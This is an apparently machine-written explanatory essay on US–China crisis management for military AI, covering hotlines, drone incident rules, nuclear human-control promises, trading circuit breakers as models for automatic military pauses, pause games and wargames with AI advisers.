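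China had also suspended several kinds of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restore them in November 2023, and most resumed in 2024. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, then head of the Pentagon, said the two countries would set up further military channels to keep incidents from escalating.

The memorandum promised in September 2026 would add to these. In mid-November the two sides were still negotiating it and hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit, but disagreements inside the US administration were slowing them down, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by a Russian magazine (Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*). Unusually, the hesitation seems to have been on the US side.

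### Seat belts and speeding

Chinese officials have compared crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage people to drive too fast. In Beijing's view, the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China's coast, and the remedy is for them to leave. A reliable hotline would help manage each incident and so make it easier for Washington to keep sending them. Jervis made the same argument about the brakes in a game of Chicken. Suspending talks also lets China protest with little loss to itself and without hurting anyone.

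Officers may have a more ordinary reason not to answer the phone. A Chinese commander who picks up an hour after a collision has to say something, but may not be allowed to speak about it until the party leadership has decided what happened.

American officials think silence is dangerous because, like the Iranian operator who shot down Flight PS752, they can't tell whether their message has failed to arrive or somebody is considering it. If fighters take off from Hainan during the silence, they have to guess whether the pilots are looking for survivors or for another American plane.

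The disagreement depends on how much a hotline would increase the number of close encounters. Suppose there are 100 a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a serious clash. That makes 0.1 clashes a year, or one a decade. If a hotline would defuse 30 per cent of them, the rate falls to 0.07. But if the United States feels safer and encounters rise by half, the rate becomes 0.105, slightly higher than without the hotline. The hotline reduces the risk only if encounters increase by less than about 43 per cent.

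The figures are invented, but they help identify what to look for. American surveillance flights continued while China refused to talk in 2022 and 2023, which is evidence that silence did little to discourage them. If so, restoring the calls probably doesn't encourage them much either. Beijing's argument is stronger for new kinds of operation, such as sending large numbers of drones close to the coast, which a government might not risk without a way to explain accidents.

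### Agreements on AI incidents

In 2021 Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. They modeled it on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of their warships harassing and sometimes bumping into each other. The 1972 agreement banned mock attacks on the other side's vessels, required ships to signal what they were about to do, and had the two navies exchange information about incidents and meet every year to discuss them. It didn't limit the number of ships or where they could go.

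A version for drones could work similarly, with rules for how uncrewed craft behave near other forces and a procedure for when one goes wrong. Compliance would be easier to verify than a promise about nuclear command, because radar can show whether a drone kept its distance without anyone having to reveal software.

But the 1972 agreement worked partly because a captain who came too close could look across at the other bridge, signal and turn away. A drone has no captain on board, and its owner may not know why it changed course. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether software or a remote pilot was steering, so the rules would have to apply to every uncrewed craft. Governments might also use software as an excuse. The rules could address this by making each government responsible for what its drones do, whatever the cause.

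China might object, as it does to hotlines, that such rules would legitimise the American presence near its coast. But China also operates many drones near its neighbours and American bases, and would sometimes need to explain what its own drones had done.

The channel announced in September 2026 is less specific. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese version is almost identical but says "AI incidents". Neither version defines an incident or names the office that would answer. An AI-assisted cyberattack on a bank or a company losing control of a model might count. A stray military drone could fall under this channel or the separate military memorandum, and an officer with half an hour to give a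 warning should not have to work out which. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. Those groups would do well to decide first which office answers.

### One stray drone

In this invented example, an unarmed American surveillance drone is flying over the South China Sea, 150 kilometres from Chinese airspace, when it loses its radio link. It should turn for home automatically, but it carries on towards a naval base on Hainan at 300 kilometres an hour. The two sides have 30 minutes before it reaches Chinese airspace.

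| Time after the link fails | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | The American duty officer calls China's southern theatre command, gives the drone's position, course and speed, and explains that it is unarmed and out of control. |
| 6 minutes | Both commands agree to a halt. For two hours they keep all their other drones at least 100 kilometres away from this one. The Americans add that they will not treat shooting it down as an attack. |
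| 15 minutes | A Chinese fighter pilot inspects the drone and sees no weapons. |
| 30 minutes | The drone enters Chinese airspace. China shoots it down or lets it fly on until it crashes. |
| 2 hours 6 minutes | The halt ends unless both commanders extend it. |
| 2 days | The United States hands over a record of the flight. |
| 30 days | The United States explains the cause, and officers from both sides meet to discuss it. |

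The call helps most by giving the Chinese information they can check. Their radar can confirm the course and speed, and their pilot can look for weapons. The caller leaves out the cause because nobody knows it after four minutes. In 2022, India gave a cause within two days and had to change it.

The halt removes other drones that might make it harder to tell what is happening. If a second one heads for Hainan, the Chinese can be fairly sure that it isn't part of the same accident, unless the Americans call again. The halt also stops the two sides' automated patrols from reacting to each other. Each side loses only a little surveillance for two hours, although each might be tempted to cheat.

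The American assurance about shooting the drone down requires a bigger sacrifice, because the United States gives up an expensive aircraft and China may recover the wreckage and study it. But the assurance removes the most likely route to a wider fight, and it is hard to see why a government would offer it if the flight were the start of an attack.

If nobody in China answers, the American officer could broadcast the same facts on the international emergency frequency, which the fighter pilot can hear. The pilot might not believe them, but would at least know what to look for.

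China would still wonder whether the malfunction was a pretext for photographing the base. It couldn't tell from one incident, but it might from a series. Suppose that one random failure in ten would send a drone over a naval base. If failures are independent, the chance that three in a row would all do so is 1 in 1,000. But a single software fault could send every drone the same way, so the explanation after 30 days matters even though the crisis is long over by then.

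### Is the promise too weak?

Saltini and Pan think that barring machines from launching nuclear weapons on their own does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. An AI system can report an attack that isn't happening, and the error can spread through connected systems before anyone notices. The person making the final decision may trust the system too much, or distrust it and hesitate when it is right. All of this can happen without breaking a promise of human control, so they worry that the promise gives a "false sense of security".

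Saltini and Pan would rather have governments limit the outcome, as regulators do with nuclear power stations. Early safety rules listed the equipment a reactor had to have. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. The commission explains this approach with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip cord or automatic device. Saltini and Pan suggest that the United States and China could agree to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year, with whatever mixture of people and machines achieves it.

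To see whether a system meets the limit, analysts would draw an event tree like the one for the Taiwan war. Suppose that an AI system invents a threat once every ten years. Backup systems miss 1 in 100 of these errors, operators miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and a leader orders a launch in 1 in 10 of the cases that get through. The yearly risk is:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001

That risk is 1 in a million, ten times the proposed limit, even with a human in the loop twice. If the operators look at the same merged data as the backup systems, they might miss half of the remaining errors instead of 1 in 100. The risk would then rise to 1 in 20,000, or 500 times the limit, but the 2024 promise does not distinguish between any of these systems.

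The proposal's weakness is that nobody can measure such small risks directly. In about 80 years, no country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident. Assuming a constant risk, that record rules out only an annual risk above about 1 in 27, with 95 per cent confidence. Any lower figure depends on estimates of how often software fails and how often people notice, and on a guess at the chance that a leader believes a false warning. Saltini and Pan admit that their methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, and that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the promise of human control guarantees.

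A numerical limit would also be harder to verify than its proponents suggest. To check China's figure, American analysts would need to know how Chinese warning systems fail, information that would also help an attacker. Each country could more easily use the method on its own systems and tell the other only that it does so.

Kimball takes a middle position, arguing that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient. Kimball's proposals include automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. The reports look most achievable because a government can choose what to put in them.

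### The case for a modest promise

According to AI Frontiers, Biden and Xi found it easy to agree because neither would ever have considered giving up the decision to use nuclear weapons. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order their use. The explanation seems right about the two men, but the promise could also matter for their successors. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, and a future government that feared losing its leadership in a first strike might want something similar. Its own officials could then point out that the country had promised to keep the decision under human control.

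The promise is also easy to keep, since it only requires both countries to continue doing what they already prefer, and that makes it more believable. McGuire considers it "profoundly wrong" to interpret the aim as keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether, because he expects AI to improve early warning a great deal. A broader ban would require both countries to give up something they want and to trust, without being able to check, that the other had done the same. Bessent's version is more ambitious, which makes it harder to keep and less believable. McGuire thinks the United States will probably need fully autonomous conventional weapons at some point, and if it fields them, Beijing may doubt the rest of the promise too.

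China rarely agrees to say anything about its nuclear policy, so Vaddi considers it a success in itself that both governments agreed to the same sentence. People outside government now mostly discuss how to put the commitment into practice. Despite their criticism, Saltini and Pan also want the two countries to build on it.

They disagree with the former officials mainly about whether a small promise leads to larger ones or replaces them. The first view has a little support, because the AI dialogue and the incident channel followed in the two years since Lima. But nothing shows that the Lima sentence led to either, and neither would limit what software may present to a president.

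## Stock-market trading halts as a model for automatic pauses

In the stray-drone example, the halt starts only after a duty officer has reached the other side by telephone. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, and several writers want something similar for military AI. Some market halts have gone wrong, which is relevant to designing a military version.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

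On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff from two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together and published their main findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects those findings.

Prices were already falling that day because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund manager started to sell 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of big American companies. The manager used a program that was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The program therefore sold faster when trading was heavy, even if collapsing prices were the cause.

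High-frequency traders, whose computers can buy and resell within a fraction of a second, bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so at 2:41 they began selling as well, and soon they were mostly trading with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading counted as volume, so the fund manager's program sped up.

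By then E-mini prices had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and very few buyers were left. According to the exchange's account, available from the SEC, the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second in the final moments. Almost half of that drop came from stop orders and took five thousandths of a second. A stop order is a standing instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level, so each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next.

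At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt, but no trades could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

### What five seconds changed

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the halt led to the recovery by giving buyers time to return. CME has an obvious interest in saying so, but the regulators' staff also found that selling pressure eased and interest in buying grew during the five seconds. The best evidence is that the fund manager's program kept selling during the recovery. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, while prices were rising, so the market recovered because other traders came back.

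None of this proves that the halt caused the recovery, since low prices might have attracted buyers a few seconds later anyway. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a halt that starts only after an extreme fall will often come close to the lowest price, whether or not it helps.

The five-second halt interrupted a chain of automatic sales, though it was too short for a person to investigate anything. That may have been enough because there was no major news to digest. An official advisory committee thought the halt had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after a major event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

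The halt covered only the futures, and ordinary shares kept trading. Many firms had set their computers to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check what was happening, and these firms stopped offering to buy while they were paused. In the 20 minutes before 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' value moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The futures halt, which applied to everyone in that market, came just before a recovery, but the firms' separate pauses probably made things worse for whoever was still trading.

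### More halts, and a bad morning in 2015

American exchanges already had a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that stops all trading after a large fall. It did not trigger in 2010 because the market fell about 9 per cent, short of the 10 per cent threshold. The SEC approved circuit breakers for individual stocks that June, on a trial basis. In May 2012 it approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. This prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent price, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band.

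The SEC also approved changes to the market-wide breaker. A fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 now stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent ends the day's trading, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

On 24 August 2015 share prices fell steeply at the opening because of fears about China's economy. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, or about four each. Most such products are funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This becomes risky if trading in either might halt before they have completed both trades. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* reports that the SEC's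 chair later said some funds had sold for much less than their holdings were worth.

Many of the halts probably started from a wrong reference price. If nobody had traded a security in the opening auction, the rules used the midpoint between the opening bid and the opening offer. If a fund's shares are worth $48, but the only bid is $20 and the only offer is $50, the midpoint is $35, and a band of 10 per cent either way forbids a sale at the fair price. An analysis described in an SEC document found that most halts that day were in securities with no opening trade, and the exchanges changed the rule in July 2016. The exchanges had also made matters worse by responding inconsistently to the halts, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016).

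A military trigger could fail in the same way. If software learned what normal activity looks like from a quiet month, a routine exercise could set off a halt.

### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 per cent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7 per cent it stopped for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the market hit both limits. On 7 January it closed within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute halt, so investors had less than 15 minutes to trade. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) notes that the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer.

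In the magnet effect, people rush to act before an expected halt and so bring it on. Suppose you own Chinese shares and plan to sell some this week, but are in no hurry. The index is down 5.5 per cent. If the fall reaches 7 per cent before you sell, you can't sell until tomorrow, at a price nobody can predict, so you sell now. Your sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which gives the next shareholder even more reason to hurry.

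Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled the effect in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* by comparing a market with a breaker to one without. In the model, price swings grow sharply as the market nears the threshold, making the market more and more likely to reach it. Their data on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 broadly fit this prediction. But falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, which makes it harder to tell from the data how much of the turbulence the breaker caused.

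The same doubt applies to China. The regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Other investors had another reason to sell, because a ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts delayed the market's return to a realistic price and added to volatility, though researchers disagree about whether the magnet effect occurred.

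Chen advises setting thresholds wide enough to allow a market's normal swings, and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on price alone. In March 2020 the American breaker stopped the market four times in ten days, and Chen saw no obvious sign of a breakdown before those halts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a related conclusion using another model, in which a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by a price level.

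### From flash crash to flash war

Paul Scharre drew on these crashes in a 2018 article, also carried by the think tank CNAS (2018), to argue that automated weapons could escalate a conflict as fast as trading programs make a market fall, and that battlefields have no circuit breakers. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre said that armed forces would feel pressure to match a rival's faster systems even if those systems made bad decisions, and asked how anyone would end a war fought at superhuman speed.

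The flash crash is good evidence that interacting programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted. It is weaker evidence about how fast a war would escalate, because a trade takes a fraction of a second while a drone needs minutes to cross a strait. Scharre's fear best fits cyberattacks, electronic jamming and software that advises commanders, since none of these requires a vehicle or weapon to travel.

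The most detailed proposal for a military circuit breaker is *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by the army officer Kyle Brown, the mathematician Julian Gould and the ethicist and former bond trader Jesse Hamilton. They propose measuring escalation by factors such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the measure rose too quickly, AI systems on every side would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued. Arms treaties would require the mechanism.

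In *Untying the OODA Loop*, a US Army War College article, White (2026) also urges commanders to set up automated circuit breakers. White is concerned about software that predicts an event and acts as soon as its confidence passes a set level. A commander could install such a breaker without a treaty, but it would stop only one side.

No armed force is publicly known to use an automatic halt to limit escalation. The Belfer Center describes a similar mechanism, warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians or symbols marking humanitarian sites. These systems protect people near a target but do not require the enemy to pause as well.

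### A possible halt at sea

In this invented example, two rival navies patrol a strait with armed drones and agree on the following rules in peacetime.

| Part of the halt | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Within ten minutes, each side's drones have responded three times to a hostile act by the other's, such as jamming, aiming a weapons radar or firing. |
| What stops | Drones stop firing and approaching the other side. Software stops recommending attacks. |
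| What keeps working | Radar, communications and surveillance from a distance, as well as interceptors for missiles already on their way. |
| How long it lasts | 30 minutes, with one extension if both sides agree. It ends early for a side that comes under attack. |
| Who restarts | A named admiral on each side. If the time runs out first, a person has to approve every hostile act until the admirals have spoken. |

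The trigger depends on a pattern of rapid responses because this distinguishes a flash war from an ordinary battle. It uses acts that both sides can detect, so their counts should roughly agree. But it would miss slower errors. In spring 2026, an American analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship, as Biddle recounts in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (2026), citing CNN. A trigger based on speed would not have activated, because no machines were exchanging fire, and the report instead needed a human reviewer with another source.

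Stopping AI recommendations is as important as stopping drones. In Johnson's fictional war of 2030, people approved the strikes, so a halt covering only autonomous weapons would have left the main danger in place. During a halt, officers could still draft and withdraw plans, much as traders could enter and cancel orders during the trading halt in May 2010.

The rules could create a magnet effect of their own. An officer who has seen two exchanges and expects a third to trigger the halt might fire the most valuable missiles first. A secret threshold would make this harder, but then the other navy could not tell whether a halt had begun. A better remedy is to reduce what a crew loses in a halt. Investors in China stood to lose a whole day's trading, but a crew that keeps its interceptors and waits only half an hour loses much less.

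An enemy could also set off the halt on purpose by provoking three quick responses, then use the 30 minutes to move troops by a route the drones had been blocking. Brown, Gould and Hamilton recognise this problem, and suggest including subtler forms of aggression in the measure of escalation and letting defenders respond in proportion. They also accept that a defender might lose some ground, which they consider better than a wider war, though the defender may well disagree.

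### Nobody runs both sides

An exchange can stop everyone because the trades take place on its computers, so a trader who ignores the halt has nowhere to trade. Two navies have no shared machine that could block an order to fire, so each has to stop its own forces and trust the other to do the same. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, as they did in 2010.

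*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more broadly that commercial AI succeeds partly because of supportive institutions that war may lack. Stock-market regulators also had many chances to correct their mistakes. American regulators changed their thresholds several times, and the Chinese regulator withdrew its circuit breaker after four days. Two adversaries, however, would have to renegotiate a faulty trigger, possibly after it had failed in battle.

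Governments are not close to creating a common operator. China, Israel, Russia and the United States all declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2025 to hold informal exchanges on the subject, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Even under a binding treaty, each armed force would still decide when to switch off its own systems.

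### The pause game

A simple game between two states, A and B, shows why this matters. Each state decides whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both do best if both pause, but pausing alone is the worst result. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will pause. Pausing is then worth 4p to A on average, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pausing is better if:

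4p > 2 + p, which means p > 2/3

If each state thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to pause, both will continue and get a payoff of 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paused. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive. A hotline call could help, because neither state gains by breaking a joint pause, so each has reason to believe the other's promise to pause.

Now suppose that a state gets 5 instead of 3 for attacking a paused opponent, perhaps because the attack destroys the opponent's missiles on the ground. If B pauses, A gets 5 by continuing and 4 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better either way, however sure A is that B will pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Brown, Gould and Hamilton use to explain why software designed to win battles might escalate. A promise to pause is worth little in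 this version, since a state that planned to attack would make the same promise.

The two states therefore have to change the payoffs to get a joint pause. The next table starts from the second version and adds three measures one after another.

| Situation | Lone pauser gets | Other side gets | Pausing is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack pays well | 0 | 5 | Never |
| Plus verification | 1 | 4.5 | Never |
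| Plus defensive exceptions | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1/2 |
| Plus survivable forces | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1/4 |

Verification means that each side can quickly see whether the other has stopped. Radar can show within minutes that drones are still approaching, so the victim of a broken pause can start defending itself sooner. The attacker then gains less, but in this example it still gains more than the 4 it would get from pausing. Verification also works only for visible actions. Neither navy can inspect the other's software, and a cyberattack may go unnoticed for the full half-hour.

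Defensive exceptions let a paused ship shoot down incoming missiles, which protects a side that pauses alone and makes an attack less rewarding. But they also create a loophole, because some naval missiles can hit both aircraft and ships, so a launcher kept ready for defense could also be used to attack. If both sides exploited this, a joint pause would be worth less to them. If its value in the third row of the table fell from 4 to 3, each side would again do better by continuing, whatever the other did.

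Survivable forces, such as missile submarines at sea, are the most robust of the three measures, because they make a surprise attack less rewarding even if nobody detects it in time. They are also the hardest to arrange for a particular crisis, because a country without them needs years to build them.

States that expect to meet again have another reason to pause. Suppose that a surprise attack is still worth 5 points, and that after one state breaks a pause, neither ever pauses again. The state that breaks it gains 1 point now (5 instead of 4) but loses 2 points in every later incident (2 instead of 4). If q is the chance that each incident will be followed by another, keeping the pause is worthwhile when q is at least 1/3. For rival drone patrols that meet every week, q is well above 1/3. For a government that expects to win the whole war in the next hour, q is below 1/3, because it may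 never need the other side's trust again.

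## Wargames in which people command with AI

The pause game used invented payoffs, and real officials might weigh the same choices differently. Wargames let researchers watch people make such decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, said in an interview for the institution that a wargame has human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. In several recent games, researchers have asked experienced people how far they would trust military AI in a crisis between nuclear powers.

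### A carrier group near Taiwan

Schneider has run a US–China game for several years, with players taking either side. The American version, described to players in the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), is set in 2026. Washington has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has held large exercises around the island, and an American carrier group has arrived. Chinese militia boats steer dangerously close to the American ships. The militia crews shoot at an American helicopter with light weapons but apparently hit nothing, and the carrier group's commander decides not to return fire.

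The players are officials one rank below the cabinet. The commander wants to switch on an AI system that would link the defences of all the ships, tell friend from foe and decide which targets to fire at first. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can fire by itself or wait for a human order, and according to the briefing it is 25 to 30 per cent more effective when it acts alone. The players advise a president who wants, in this order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The first two priorities seem to favour using the system, while the third favours caution.

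The Vox journalist Joshua Keating played the Chinese version in autumn 2025 and later described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026). The players, mostly political staffers and China specialists, played generals advising Xi Jinping. This time the AI system was Chinese and had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Keating's group switched it on but required a human order before it could fire, and all the other groups also kept a human in the loop. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American vessel, killing some of the people aboard. The United States then moved towards a formal alliance with Taiwan.

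Keating writes that the group's caution was not enough, but no amount of caution over the settings would have prevented the malfunction, because it was in the script.

| Event in the Chinese version | Who decided |
|---|---|
| The crisis becomes too complex for commanders to follow | Designers |
| China switches the AI system on | Players, in Keating's group |
| The system needs a human order to fire | Players, in every group |
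| The system malfunctions and kills Americans | Designers |
| Washington moves towards an alliance with Taiwan | Designers |
| China keeps the human in the loop as the crisis worsens | Players, in every group |

The game is therefore evidence that people under pressure may want such a system and still refuse to let it fire on its own. It can't show whether a human order would prevent an accident, because the designers imposed the accident on every team. They had a good reason to do so, since teams are much easier to compare when they all face the same second crisis.

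The accident is also believable, even with a careful person in charge. In the American version, it comes after three days and hundreds of incidents. Suppose the system judges 200 encounters with 95 per cent accuracy, so it gets 10 wrong. If 5 of those are harmless boats mistaken for attackers, and an officer has a 90 per cent chance of catching each mistake, the chance that the officer misses at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A team worried about accidents should therefore ask how many encounters the system will judge, as well as who gives the order.

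The players may also have kept control because they saw automation as escalation in itself. In the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating said that people still see it that way. A former head of US Strategic Command had told Keating he would recommend a much more aggressive American posture if North Korea automated its nuclear launches.

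### Experts and early language models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used the American version for an experiment with 214 people from government, the military, intelligence and universities, in 48 teams. The researchers randomly varied the AI system's stated accuracy in assessing threats (70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent) and its crew's training (basic or thorough).

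In the second half, the president has used the weapon regardless of what the team advised, and it has killed Chinese militia members. The researchers varied China's reaction. Beijing either claims control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, or condemns the United States but calls for calm.

China's reaction changed what the experts recommended, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. This is surprising, because a system that is right 70 per cent of the time makes six times as many mistakes as one that is right 95 per cent of the time. The players may have paid little attention to the figures, or they may have cared mainly about keeping control and not provoking China, concerns that higher accuracy would do little to change. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because it had only about 24 teams at each level of accuracy.

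Lamparth and colleagues gave the same game to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and had each simulate teams of players. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number of actions that matched in this way was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI system pick targets while a human decided whether to fire.

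The models were worst at imitating arguments between players. Their simulated players rarely disagreed, even when instructed to, and the researchers called this a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. One purpose of a pause is to give a doubtful colleague time to object, and a simulated team in which nobody objects can't show whether that works.

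The experiment also shows how much a wargame's results depend on scoring. Lamparth and colleagues classed each action as aggressive or de-escalatory, and they counted gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare one kind of player with another. It would be badly misleading in a test of pausing, because a team that used the extra time to find out what China was doing would score as more aggressive.

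### When the rival's AI is unknown

In early 2023, CSIS ran two games for 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the players led Green State, which had promised to defend its ally Orange State against Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. The organisers randomly split the players into two groups. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces and government, while the other knew only that Purple had some AI.

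Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent each round. The script began with a crisis over disputed waters. Purple then struck two of Orange's bases, killing four Green advisers. In the last round, Purple attacked Green's satellites, warning radars and bomber bases and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups did not differ significantly in how forceful their choices were, and players in both groups looked for ways to talk to Purple. Some were willing to slow down their own operations to make time for diplomacy. The groups differed significantly only in the last round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while those who didn't know chose a harder conventional attack, hoping to shock Purple into stopping.

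CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but its games are too small to support this. With about 15 people in each group, a statistical test would usually miss a difference even if 30 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other chose an option. The players also talked to each other before choosing, so the 29 people's choices came from only a handful of separate discussions. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games could show the effect of knowing about a rival's AI but not the effect of the AI itself. CSIS itself suggests adding a rival without AI.

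The significant result also calls for caution, because CSIS reports about six main comparisons between the groups. If knowledge of Purple's AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would look significant. The result is plausible, though, because people who can't tell how an opponent makes decisions may well prefer to destroy its weapons.

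Some players who knew about Purple's AI wanted to buy time in a riskier way, by attacking the systems that helped Purple's leaders decide. They thought this would slow the crisis and give people on both sides a chance to respond. But Purple might see it as the start of an attack on its leadership. In the other group, some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working from old information and giving even worse advice. Green could avoid both dangers by delaying its own strike instead.

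### Questioning the adviser

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, held about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered technology and regional experts an imaginary AI assistant that could propose military options and predict their consequences. The assistant was meant to save time, but it gave the experts more to discuss. Before considering its proposals, they wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to check its advice against that of the human specialists in the room.

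They also had to consider a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president, which could put leaders under public pressure much as the deepfakes of May 2025 did.

Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that this slowness might make the United States lose the initiative and spend the crisis reacting to China. They also see a benefit, because an assistant that raised neglected options could break up groupthink, provided that people felt free to disagree with it. A junior analyst might hesitate to do so. One expert compared having an AI at the table to having Henry Kissinger there.

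The workshop doesn't show whether slowness helped, because it was a discussion with no faster group for comparison and no opponent using the time. That probably depends on what a government can no longer do after waiting. A blockade takes days or weeks to exhaust an island's supplies, so an afternoon of questions would usually do little harm. In the last round of the CSIS games, Purple was bombing airfields, and Green might have lost many of its aircraft in the same afternoon. In the Hoover game, the ships' crews might have only seconds to fire, but the officials had a week to plan, so they could spend a day questioning the system before switching it on.

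Some of the experts' questions can be answered before a crisis. Officials can learn in training how an assistant works and where it tends to fail, as Chivvis and Kavanagh recommend. That would leave more time in a crisis for questions that arise only then, such as whether a particular video is real.

Time to explain an accident may be especially valuable when a machine caused it. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when a human operator did. If that finding holds, China's generals in Keating's game could not count on calming Washington by blaming a malfunction, and would need to show that they had switched the system off.

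### How to test a pause

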